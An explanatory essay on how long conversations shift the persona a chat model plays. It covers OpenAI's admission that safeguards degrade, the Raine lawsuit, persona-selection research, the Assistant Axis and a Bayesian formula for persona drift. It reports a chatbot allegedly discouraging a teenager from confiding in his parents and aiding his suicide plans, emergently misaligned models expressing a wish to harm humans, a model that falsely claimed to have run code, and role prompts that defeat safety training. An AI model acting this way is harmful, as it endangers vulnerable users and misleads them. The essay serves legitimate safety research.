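# Long conversations as evidence: how accumulated context can shift the persona a language model plays

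## Why long chats are a safety problem, and the explanation under test

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and to point people in distress towards help. This training often works less well late in a long conversation than at the start. One proposed explanation, called in-context inference, is that the model uses the conversation so far as evidence about which character it is playing and which task it is doing, and that enough of this evidence can outweigh the training.

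### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may correctly name a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens and did not explain why it does. It also listed a separate fault, which is that the classifiers meant to block harmful content sometimes underestimate how serious that content is.

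On the same day, Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, the complaint alleges that he began discussing his mental health with ChatGPT in November and suicide in January, and that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his parents and assisted with his plans.

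OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats, which needed more context. Neither the allegations nor the defence settles what part the length of the conversations played. Even if there were more than 100 referrals, they could have become rarer over the months, which is the pattern in OpenAI's own hotline example.

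A San Francisco court has since consolidated the Raine case with eleven others (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes new suits by eight state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety.

Simulations give a more systematic picture than court papers can. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) ran 810 mental-health conversations between chatbots and simulated users and scored every turn for concerning behaviour. On average, the scores rose as the conversations went on (p < 0.001), but the pattern varied with the profile of the simulated user. Some conversations hardly escalated, some escalated gradually, some showed concerning behaviour straight after the first turn and continued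 to show it, and some got worse and then recovered. An explanation therefore has to account for long conversations that stay safe or recover, as well as those that go wrong.

### How a chat works

A model's context is the text it reads before writing its next reply. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or operator that the user does not normally see. The messages from both sides follow, along with any documents the user has attached and the output of any tools, such as web searches.

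Within a chat, a language model's only memory of earlier messages is the text it receives at each turn. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for software developers, explains that this input consists of the whole previous history plus the new message, and that the reply then becomes part of the next input. When a user writes "what about the second one?" in the tenth message, the model can answer because its input includes all nine earlier exchanges. On recent Claude models, the context also keeps the reasoning that the model wrote before its earlier replies.

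The context has a maximum size, called the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or fragments of words). The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. When a conversation approaches the limit, the application can ask the model to summarize it, then replace the original turns with the summary. This is called compaction. Memory between separate chats works similarly. The model writes notes in one conversation, and the application inserts them as text at the start of the next. A tone or role that gets into a summary or note could therefore outlast the turns in which it arose.

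A reply depends on the context and on the model's weights, the numbers set during training that encode everything the model has learned. The weights do not change during a chat, so OpenAI's remark that safety training "may degrade" cannot mean that the training wears off with use. Unless the operator switches to another model midway, the same weights produce the first reply and the thousandth. Apart from some randomness in word choice, only the context differs, so the question is how a long context affects a fixed model.

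### Pretraining, post-training and personas

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a chat model, the model learns to predict how documents continue, across a vast collection of books, articles, code and online discussions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting text well requires modelling the people in it. In their example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what David wants and how someone in his position would act. A persona is a character of this kind, with its traits and manner, as expressed in the model's output. After pretraining, a model can produce a great many personas.

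A pretrained model can already serve as a crude assistant if the developer formats the input as a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and the model writes the Assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues recount that Askell and colleagues improved on this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question. The model then answered helpfully because a helpful answer was the most probable continuation.

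In post-training, the second stage, developers train the model further on dialogues of this kind, adjusting its weights to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. The resulting character, helpful and harmless by default, is the Assistant persona. It is distinct from the model, the program that generates the Assistant's lines and could generate another character's. Anthropic likens post-training to choosing one character from an enormous cast and placing it centre stage. It concedes that even the people who shape this character do not fully know who it is, since much of its personality comes from associations in the training text.

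The sample conversations of 2021 are a case of in-context learning, in which the context alone changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. In a simpler case, the context lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. A capable model supplies the French without being asked, because it can infer the task from the examples. In the 2021 experiment, the model could infer a character as well. If fourteen conversations can establish a helpful Assistant in a model without post-training, it is reasonable to ask how many conversations of another sort it takes to displace the Assistant in a post-trained model.

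### Earlier turns as evidence

Throughout a chat, a model is predicting the next line of a transcript. That line depends on who is speaking and what kind of exchange this is, and the transcript contains information about both. A passage that is more probable under one persona than under another is evidence for the first. When a chat begins, there is little evidence, and post-training has made the Assistant persona much more likely than any other. Later turns add evidence, most of them only slightly. If enough of them fit another character better, that character's line becomes the most probable continuation, and the model may lose the Assistant's caution.

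*The persona selection model* states the general idea that post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, each with its own probability, and that the earlier conversation shifts those probabilities further. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a mathematical model in which evidence from the context accumulates on top of a starting belief. In this literature, "belief" is a technical term for a probability that researchers infer from the model's outputs, and it implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

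An invented chat shows how the process could work. A user asks for corrections to a resignation letter. The model fixes two commas and suggests a more polite ending, much as the Assistant would. The user then makes fun of the boss and tells the model to loosen up, and it joins in with a joke. An adviser might do that, but a drinking companion would be more likely to. Next, the user describes a plan to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The model praises the user's nerve and mentions the risk in half a sentence. The user writes that nobody else understands and gives the model a nickname, which it uses to sign its answer. In the fifth message, the user asks whether to borrow against the house without telling their wife.

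If that question had opened the chat, the reply would probably have set out the risks and suggested talking to her first. But it is the fifth message, and it follows four exchanges in which the replies sound more and more like a loyal friend who always takes the user's side. In the novels, scripts and forum threads in the pretraining text, a friend like that rarely turns into a cautious adviser suddenly.

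No single message in this chat is an attack, and the user never asks the model to become someone else. A real chat would probably need more than four such exchanges, but if each one doubled the odds in favour of the friend, ten would be enough to offset thousand-to-one odds in favour of the Assistant. The model also wrote half of the evidence, because its joke, half-sentence about risk and signature all stayed in the context as examples of what this speaker says.

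Models infer the task in the same way. After twenty requests for scenes from a crime novel, a question about how the burglar gets past the alarm looks like a request for another scene. That reading is often correct, and a model that ignored earlier turns would be worse at conversation and could also be less safe. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to interpret an ordinary-looking request in light of earlier signs of distress, which improved safe responses by 50% in the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Treating context as evidence is a large part of what makes these models useful, but it becomes a safety problem when the evidence favors a persona other than the Assistant.

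### Three rival explanations

Length itself may impair the model, whatever the text contains. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. Early instructions may also lose influence as they become a smaller share of the context. A 500-word system prompt makes up nine-tenths of the context when the user has typed 50 words, but about one-hundredth after 200 exchanges of 250 words each. Or repeated pressure from the user may make the model more likely to comply with a request it refused at first.

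Experiments on pressure show how hard it is to separate these explanations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. The shift rate for the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 54.7% after debate and 72.7% after the other model tried to persuade it with information. It was 13.5% when GPT-5 only read long political texts. This suggests that pressure matters more than length, although the two settings used different questions. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), simulated patients led chatbots from everyday worries towards the limits of what a chatbot should offer, over as many as 20 turns. The pressure and length increased together as the content of the conversation changed.

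A user's pushes and the model's concessions are both text in the context, so a model that gives way under pressure may be doing so by inference from that text. The explanations make different predictions about other kinds of text. If length is the cause, meaningless text should do as much harm as a real conversation of the same size. If pressure is the cause, a friendly chat in which nobody pushes should be safe at any length. If in-context inference is the cause, meaningless text should do little, but a friendly chat can move the model a long way if it reads like the talk of someone other than the Assistant. Fading instructions are harder to tell apart from inference, because repeating the system prompt should help in either case, whether by refreshing the instruction or by adding evidence for the Assistant.

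## The starting belief: why a model begins as the Assistant

If a model infers its character from the conversation, it must already favour some character before the conversation starts. In the invented chat about the restaurant, the assumed odds were a thousand to one for the Assistant over the loyal friend. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of such odds because it lets them add evidence instead of multiplying it. The prior log-odds are the logarithm of the odds before the model reads the conversation. In natural logarithms, a thousand to one is about 6.9, and even odds are zero. The higher the prior log-odds for the Assistant, the more contrary text it takes to displace it.

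### From simulators to persona selection

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", about OpenAI's GPT models, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the program that predicts text from the characters in the text. Janus called the program a simulator and the characters simulacra, and compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern how rocks and people move without sharing anyone's goals. The same model can write lines for two enemies, and either character can disappear when the scene changes.

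*janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the idea to ChatGPT. When the chatbot tells users it likes them, the model is predicting what a helpful, harmless and honest assistant would answer. If it were playing Darth Vader, it would threaten them instead. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role play and simulation are useful ways to understand how language models behave.

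*The persona selection model*, published in February 2026, holds that post-training refines one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining, and that this character's personality, preferences, beliefs and goals largely determine how the finished model behaves. The paper does not present these ideas as original.

This account also gives a rule for predicting what training will do: each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. A strict version of the rule treats training as inference. The pretrained model holds many hypotheses about who wrote a text, and each training example makes the hypotheses that predicted it more probable and the rest less so. Training examples and turns in a chat are then the same kind of evidence, and the prior log-odds at the start of a chat are the total accumulated by the end of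 training. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Evidence for the persona account

The best support for the persona account comes from how models generalise. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. This is called emergent misalignment, where narrow bad examples lead to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. The persona account's explanation is that someone who would slip security holes into another person's code is more likely than most to be malicious. It also predicts that the effect should disappear if the user asks for insecure code, because supplying it is then no sign of malice. When researchers changed the prompts in this way, the model did not become broadly misaligned. The code was essentially the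 same in both cases, so a theory based only on what the model learned to write cannot explain the difference.

The behavioural evidence is more anecdotal. *The persona selection model* reports that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a common aim of dangerous AIs in stories. It is hard to see how post-training would have rewarded either answer, and similar examples of both are easy to find in human writing. But a program that only reproduced common phrases could give some of these answers too.

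Other evidence comes from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Researchers can break these down into features that respond to particular concepts. Tools built to find features in a pretrained model usually also work on its post-trained version. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found that the feature with the most control over emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are. Post-training also creates a small share of features, under 1% in one study. Some of these concern refusal, so at least part of the Assistant's caution may not come from any earlier character.

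A later experiment complicates this account. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. The stories contained no AI characters. A model that only predicts text should have learned something about the people in the stories without changing how it plays the Assistant, which is presumably why the paper says the result may conflict with the persona selection model.

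A looser version of the persona account, in which similar characters share traits, fits the result better. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained model, Kimi-K2.6, talked about bees in about 50% of conversations and crows in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had learned both habits, and the context determined which one appeared. Post-training had made the dismissive character less likely without removing it.

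### Could something other than the persona be in charge?

*The persona selection model* leaves open whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does. At one extreme, the underlying model has its own goals and uses the Assistant only as a mask. Researchers often draw this kind of model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. At the other extreme, the model has no goals of its own and runs the Assistant the way an operating system runs a program.

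There are also possibilities in between. A simple mechanism might select whichever persona keeps the user engaged, even if no persona has that aim. Or the model might be following a plot, such as one in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt. A plot matters especially in long chats, because the model could assign a high probability to the Assistant being the speaker and still write worse lines for it as the story went on.

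Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, and it continued the text as if it were part of a file of computer code. A pretrained model might do the same, and there was no sign of a hidden agent with its own plans. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the rest of a user's message, which said that a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. It gave the harmless outcome a probability of 88% and the harmful one 1%. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

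The coin result shows that post-training affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. One explanation is that the Assistant's preferences influence everything the model writes, in which case a model that drifts into another persona might keep some of the Assistant's caution. Another is that the model has preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle the matter. They expect that much more post-training could create goals outside any persona, but they saw no sign that the persona account predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

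### Mapping the space of personas

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant among other characters in the activations of three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. They asked each model 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role per model. A typical question was how the character viewed people who take credit for others' work.

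Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it at all. The researchers discarded the responses that did not play the role. For each role, they then averaged the activations from a middle layer of the network, treating full and partial performances separately. Each average was a list of numbers, which they called a role vector, and each model had between 377 and 463 of them.

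They next applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Four to 19 directions were enough to capture 70% of the variation among the roles. The first direction was almost the same in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two. It had bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

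The researchers then located the default Assistant, using responses from each model when it was told to behave normally or had no system prompt. On the main direction, it lay only 3% of the way in from one end of the range. On the next nine directions it was somewhere in the middle, at least 27% from either end. This led them to define the Assistant Axis by a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default Assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles

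The resulting direction is close but not identical to the main direction from the component analysis. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models because the main direction might not correspond to the Assistant in every model.

The choice of roles could have influenced the result, since a list with many ghosts and bards is bound to show a contrast with office workers. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead, they found a similar main direction, running from "conscientious" and "calm" to "flippant" and "bitter". The directions in persona space account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply.

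The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering the models, or adding a chosen direction to their activations as they write. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a character who would comply with dangerous requests.

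Without steering, those prompts worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without a role got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. A single role prompt therefore multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 40 or more in every model. This shows that a short text can outweigh a great deal of post-training, but it doesn't directly measure the prior log-odds, because a helpful Assistant might agree to play a part when asked.

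### What the Assistant inherits from pretraining

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis exists before post-training. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding pretrained models. A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions, so they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength.

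Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers with supportive jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The axis therefore already had a meaning in models not yet trained to be the Assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that it comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that associations such as being an AI are added later. This evidence comes from two models, neither at the frontier.

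*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for individual traits, based on saved copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training. It found usable directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour after only 0.22% of pretraining. The directions continued to change, but even early ones could steer the finished chat model. Post-training reduced evil and sycophantic behaviour mainly at the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

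In-context inference cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, however much evidence accumulates. If post-training had erased the other characters, the prior log-odds in favour of the Assistant would be infinite, and a long chat could not shift the model away from it. The experiments suggest that the other characters remain in the model at a low probability. Lu and colleagues write that post-training moves models towards one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" them to it.

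Starting to train a model on the Assistant earlier may tie it more firmly to that persona. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents used to pretrain small models. The reflections were based on a written list of values, and each came after a marker that later introduced the Assistant's replies. Some models were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and others only near the end, but all had the same post-training.

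The models that saw the reflections from the start of pretraining followed the listed values more closely. They also chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, and this advantage grew from about 4 percentage points in the smaller training run to 19 in the larger one. But reflections near the end of pretraining gave equal or better protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. So the best timing for instilling values is not necessarily the best for protecting a model against hostile text. Minder and colleagues used models of at most 3 billion parameters and post-trained them on 300,000 single-turn conversations, so their results cannot show how long the Assistant would last in an extended chat.

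### An underspecified character

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *the void* (2025) that developers never fully decided who the Assistant was. When they first asked a pretrained model to write as a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text could not show how one behaved. The description "helpful, harmless and honest" leaves most of the personality unspecified. Models filled in the rest, and text about early chatbots then entered the training data of later models. In a comment on the essay, nostalgebraist says that most of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants came either from early human choices, perhaps careless ones, or from the models' attempts to supply missing details.

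*Story Imprinting* shows in one experiment that a model can associate the Assistant with details that nobody chose. The experiment used stories whose helpful characters differed only in their university, which appeared on items such as mugs and sweatshirts. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of characters from the other universities 21.7% of the time, although it had never been trained to present itself as a graduate of any university.

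If nostalgebraist is right, a model may assign a very high probability to the Assistant being the speaker, but a much lower one to any particular version of the Assistant's character. The chat about the restaurant could then shift the persona just by making it more likely that this Assistant is the sort who uses nicknames and takes the user's side, without replacing the Assistant with a friend. The relevant starting belief would be the odds of a cautious Assistant over an indulgent one, which could be far lower than a thousand to one.

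Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replying to nostalgebraist, agreed with most of the essay but thought that post-training would far outweigh what models read about AI in pretraining. He imagined a model with only two personas, one good and one bad. He suggested that more discussion of misaligned AI in the training text might shift the balance between them by "a couple bits", while post-training applies pressure many orders of magnitude greater. Each bit changes the odds by a factor of two, so two bits would reduce odds of 1,000 to one in favor of the good persona to 250 to one. Two more exchanges in the invented chat would have the same effect.

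Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, doubted that training resembles Bayesian inference closely enough for this kind of arithmetic, and called for research on how well early biases survive later training. Results from Minder and colleagues suggest that some do, at least in small models with modest post-training. Chris Leong pointed out that developers now specify the character they want in much more detail. That should leave less of the character for a conversation to determine, if the model learns the specification as a description of who the Assistant is and not just as a set of approved answers.

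### A character that the world confirms

Some critics of the simulator view object that it treats all characters too much alike. A model could in principle play John F. Kennedy as readily as the Assistant, but if it believed it was Kennedy, its experience would soon contradict that belief, because it could not phone his wife or sign a cheque, and people would keep asking it to fix Python programs. A model that believes it is an AI assistant finds what it expects, including users, programming tools and saved notes. Its training data also includes a great deal about how language models work, and much of its later training consists of acting on a computer and seeing the results. All of this should favour an accurate self-description, giving the Assistant an initial advantage over every other character.

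On this argument, the starting belief should be strongest where the model can check it against reality. A model should be hard to persuade that it is a president from the 1960s, and each result from a programming tool should give it more evidence that it is an AI. This evidence doesn't prevent every mistake, however, and *The persona selection model* notes that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. One could test the argument by telling a model that it is Kennedy, training it extensively on programming tasks, and seeing who it then takes itself to be, but so far this is only a thought experiment.

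Facts about the world provide less evidence about the traits that matter most in a conversation about suicide or debt, such as caution. An AI can flatter its user or promise to be their only friend without anything in the chat contradicting it, and a lonely user may well reward it with warmer replies. A model could therefore remain certain that it is an AI while losing its initial belief that it is a cautious one.

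## How belief in a persona changes as examples accumulate

In November 2025, Bigelow and colleagues published the most developed account of how a conversation moves a model away from its starting belief, a formula they revised in March 2026. It combines Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, with a discount for repeated evidence and a term for steering.

### Bayes' rule for two personas

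Suppose that the speaker in a chat is either the Assistant (A) or one other persona (c), and call the conversation so far x. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the other persona once the model has read the conversation:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) × P(c) / P(x)

Here P(c) is the probability of the other persona before the conversation, P(x | c) is how probable this conversation would be if that persona were speaking, and P(x) is the overall probability of the conversation. The result, P(c | x), is the posterior. The same equation holds for the Assistant, with A in place of c. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(x), which would be very hard to calculate:

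P(c | x) / P(A | x) = [P(c) / P(A)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | A)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log [P(x | c) / P(x | A)]

The last term is the weight of the evidence. If a drinking companion is twice as likely as a cautious adviser to make a certain joke, the joke has a weight of 0.69, the natural logarithm of two. A sentence that both are equally likely to write has a weight of zero. The log-odds here are for the other persona over the Assistant, so they start below zero when the Assistant is initially more probable. In the restaurant chat they would start at −6.9.

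The sigmoid function, written σ, turns log-odds back into a probability:

σ(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The curve of a persona's probability against accumulated evidence is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Evidence that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.02 if the log-odds start at −6, but from 0.12 to 0.50 if they start at −2. The same exchange can therefore barely change the probability early in a chat but change it a great deal later.

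### Why later examples count for less

Bigelow and colleagues mostly used contexts made up of short, uniform exchanges. The user asks whether the assistant would make a particular statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to succeed, and the assistant answers "Yes" or "No" as the other persona would. Each exchange is one shot, and N is the number of shots. The simplest assumption is that every shot is equally strong evidence against the Assistant persona, so the total evidence grows in proportion to N.

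Earlier measurements of language models did not show this. A model's surprise at the nth example, above a floor that never disappears, falls roughly as k/n^α, where k sets the scale and α is a number between 0 and 1. Adding up these amounts over N shots gives the total evidence:

k/1^α + k/2^α + … + k/N^α ≈ [k / (1 − α)] × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

γ stands for k / (1 − α). If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many shots. If α is zero, there is no discount.

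Bayes' rule does not require this discount. If the examples are independent once the persona is known, an ideal reasoner counts each one in full. The discount likely arises because real examples overlap. After nineteen questions about manipulating colleagues, the answer to a twentieth adds little new evidence. But a model that failed to use all of its evidence could produce the same curve, and the formula does not distinguish between these explanations.

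### The formula and a worked example

The complete model is:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

probability of the persona's answer = σ(log-odds)

- b is the prior log-odds of the other persona, which is negative if post-training favours the Assistant.
- N is the number of shots that fit the other persona.
- γ is the strength of the evidence.
- α is the discount for repetition.
- m is the amount of steering, positive towards the persona and negative away from it.
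- a converts steering into log-odds.

One intermediate equation in the paper has minus signs that conflict with the others, and the form above follows the paper's final model.

The steering term assumes that the activations encode belief in a persona along a straight line. Moving them m units along that line then shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the conversation contains, which is why Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to the prior. This holds only for moderate steering, because the model's answers approach chance when steering is very strong. In an ordinary chat nobody steers the model, so m is zero and the term disappears.

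The table uses invented values, with γ set to 1, α set to 0.5 and no steering, so the evidence equals the square root of N.

| Shots (N) | Evidence | Probability if b = −6 | Probability if b = −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 144 | 12 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

With b at −6, a tester who stopped after four shots would see the persona's answer 2% of the time and might conclude that the model was safe. At 64 shots, the model gives that answer 88% of the time, although only its context has changed.

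The transition point, N*, is the number of shots at which the two personas are equally probable. It follows from setting the log-odds to zero:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, N* is 36 when b is −6, which corresponds to odds of about 400 to one for the Assistant, and 144 when b is −12, which corresponds to about 160,000 to one. Multiplying the starting odds in the Assistant's favor by 400 therefore only quadruples the number of shots. More post-training of this kind would delay the change, possibly beyond the length of most chats, but could not prevent it as long as γ stayed above zero. Steering works in the same way. If it took two units off the log-odds, N* would move from 36 to 64.

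### Where the formula comes from

The theory behind the formula comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain why GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could learn a task from a few examples without being trained to do so. They proposed that every document in the pretraining text has a hidden property, which they called a concept, that runs throughout the document. For instance, a short biography usually moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the document's concept.

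A prompt can trigger the same inference. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 most often continues with "Polish". In a blog post on the theory, the Stanford AI Lab describes the prompt as "locating" a concept the model has already learned.

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for documents generated by hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unseen states and produce a word at each step. As the number of examples grows, the prediction becomes the best possible, provided that the concept occurs in pretraining and each example adds more information about it than the unnatural joins between examples take away.

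They then trained small models on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The models could not learn from examples of concepts missing from their pretraining data, or when all the pretraining documents shared one concept. If personas work in the same way, a long chat can only select characters that the model already has.

According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), the theorem depends on these assumptions and does not show that ordinary prompts work by Bayesian inference, though small models can come close to exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks.

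Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from the same theory. With two possible tasks or personas, their law can be written in two lines:

probability of the next example = w × P⁺ + (1 − w) × P⁻

log-odds of w = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K × n × log(P⁺/P⁻)

P⁺ is the probability of a typical example under the persona that the examples come from, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternative. The two ρ terms are the priors, n is the number of examples, and w is the posterior probability of the persona that the examples come from. K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example.

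One difference between this law and that of Bigelow and colleagues is that the evidence grows in direct proportion to the number of examples, with K making every example stronger or weaker by the same factor. If each shot in the worked example added one-sixth of a unit, the transition would still come at 36 shots when b was −6, but doubling b to −12 would move it only to 72 shots, not to 144. The protection a stronger prior gives therefore depends heavily on which form of growth is right.

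The second difference is that Bigelow and colleagues' curve rises to 1, while Arora and colleagues' levels off at P⁺. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model always gives the persona's answer once it assigns that persona a probability of 1. A limit of P⁺ seems more realistic outside yes-or-no questions, since even a model that assigns a flatterer persona a probability of 1 will not flatter in every reply.

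### Predictions that separate inference from its rivals

In-context inference makes five predictions that help to tell it apart from damage by length, fading instructions and user pressure:

- The content of the context sets the direction of the change. Examples of a careful adviser should make a model more careful, just as examples of a manipulator make it more manipulative.
- The change follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears its limit.
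- The order of the examples matters little.
- Counter-evidence reverses the shift.
- Length alone does nothing, because text that is equally probable under both personas has no weight.

The S-shape is the weakest of these tests, since any process with a threshold could produce it. The direction of the change is a better test, because if length simply damaged the model, we would have no reason to expect a long context to make it safer than a short one.

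Counter-evidence gives the most exact prediction. When some examples fit the other persona and some fit the Assistant, Bigelow and colleagues' derivation replaces the number of shots with a net count:

evidence = γ × N^(−α) × (shots for the other persona − shots for the Assistant)

In the worked example, 36 shots for the other persona bring its probability to 0.50. Adding ten shots that fit the Assistant raises N to 46 and lowers the net count to 26. The evidence for the other persona then falls from 6 to about 3.8, and its probability falls to about 0.10. The last ten of the 36 shots had added only about 0.9 units of evidence, so on this formula a persona is easier to remove than to establish. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula only to contexts where every example supported the same persona, so their data don't test how it handles mixed examples.

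The account has the most trouble with the order of examples, because the net count is the same in any order. But when Xie and colleagues put sets of four examples into all 24 possible orders, their small model's accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. Earlier researchers had seen similar variation in GPT-3.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that other studies found that models weight examples by their position in the context and are Bayesian only on average over different orderings. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a related failure, in which language models violate the martingale property. This property requires that a Bayesian reasoner's forecast not be expected to drift in any particular direction before new evidence arrives. The researchers who found the violation concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

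We can therefore predict only that shuffling the examples has much less effect than replacing them with ones that fit another persona. Even this applies only when the examples are interchangeable. In a real chat, a refusal followed by an apology and compliance suggests a different speaker from the same messages in reverse order.

### How models update over several turns

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compared models' beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner as evidence arrived turn by turn. It tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and predicted the next flip after each. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones often moved too far towards certainty.

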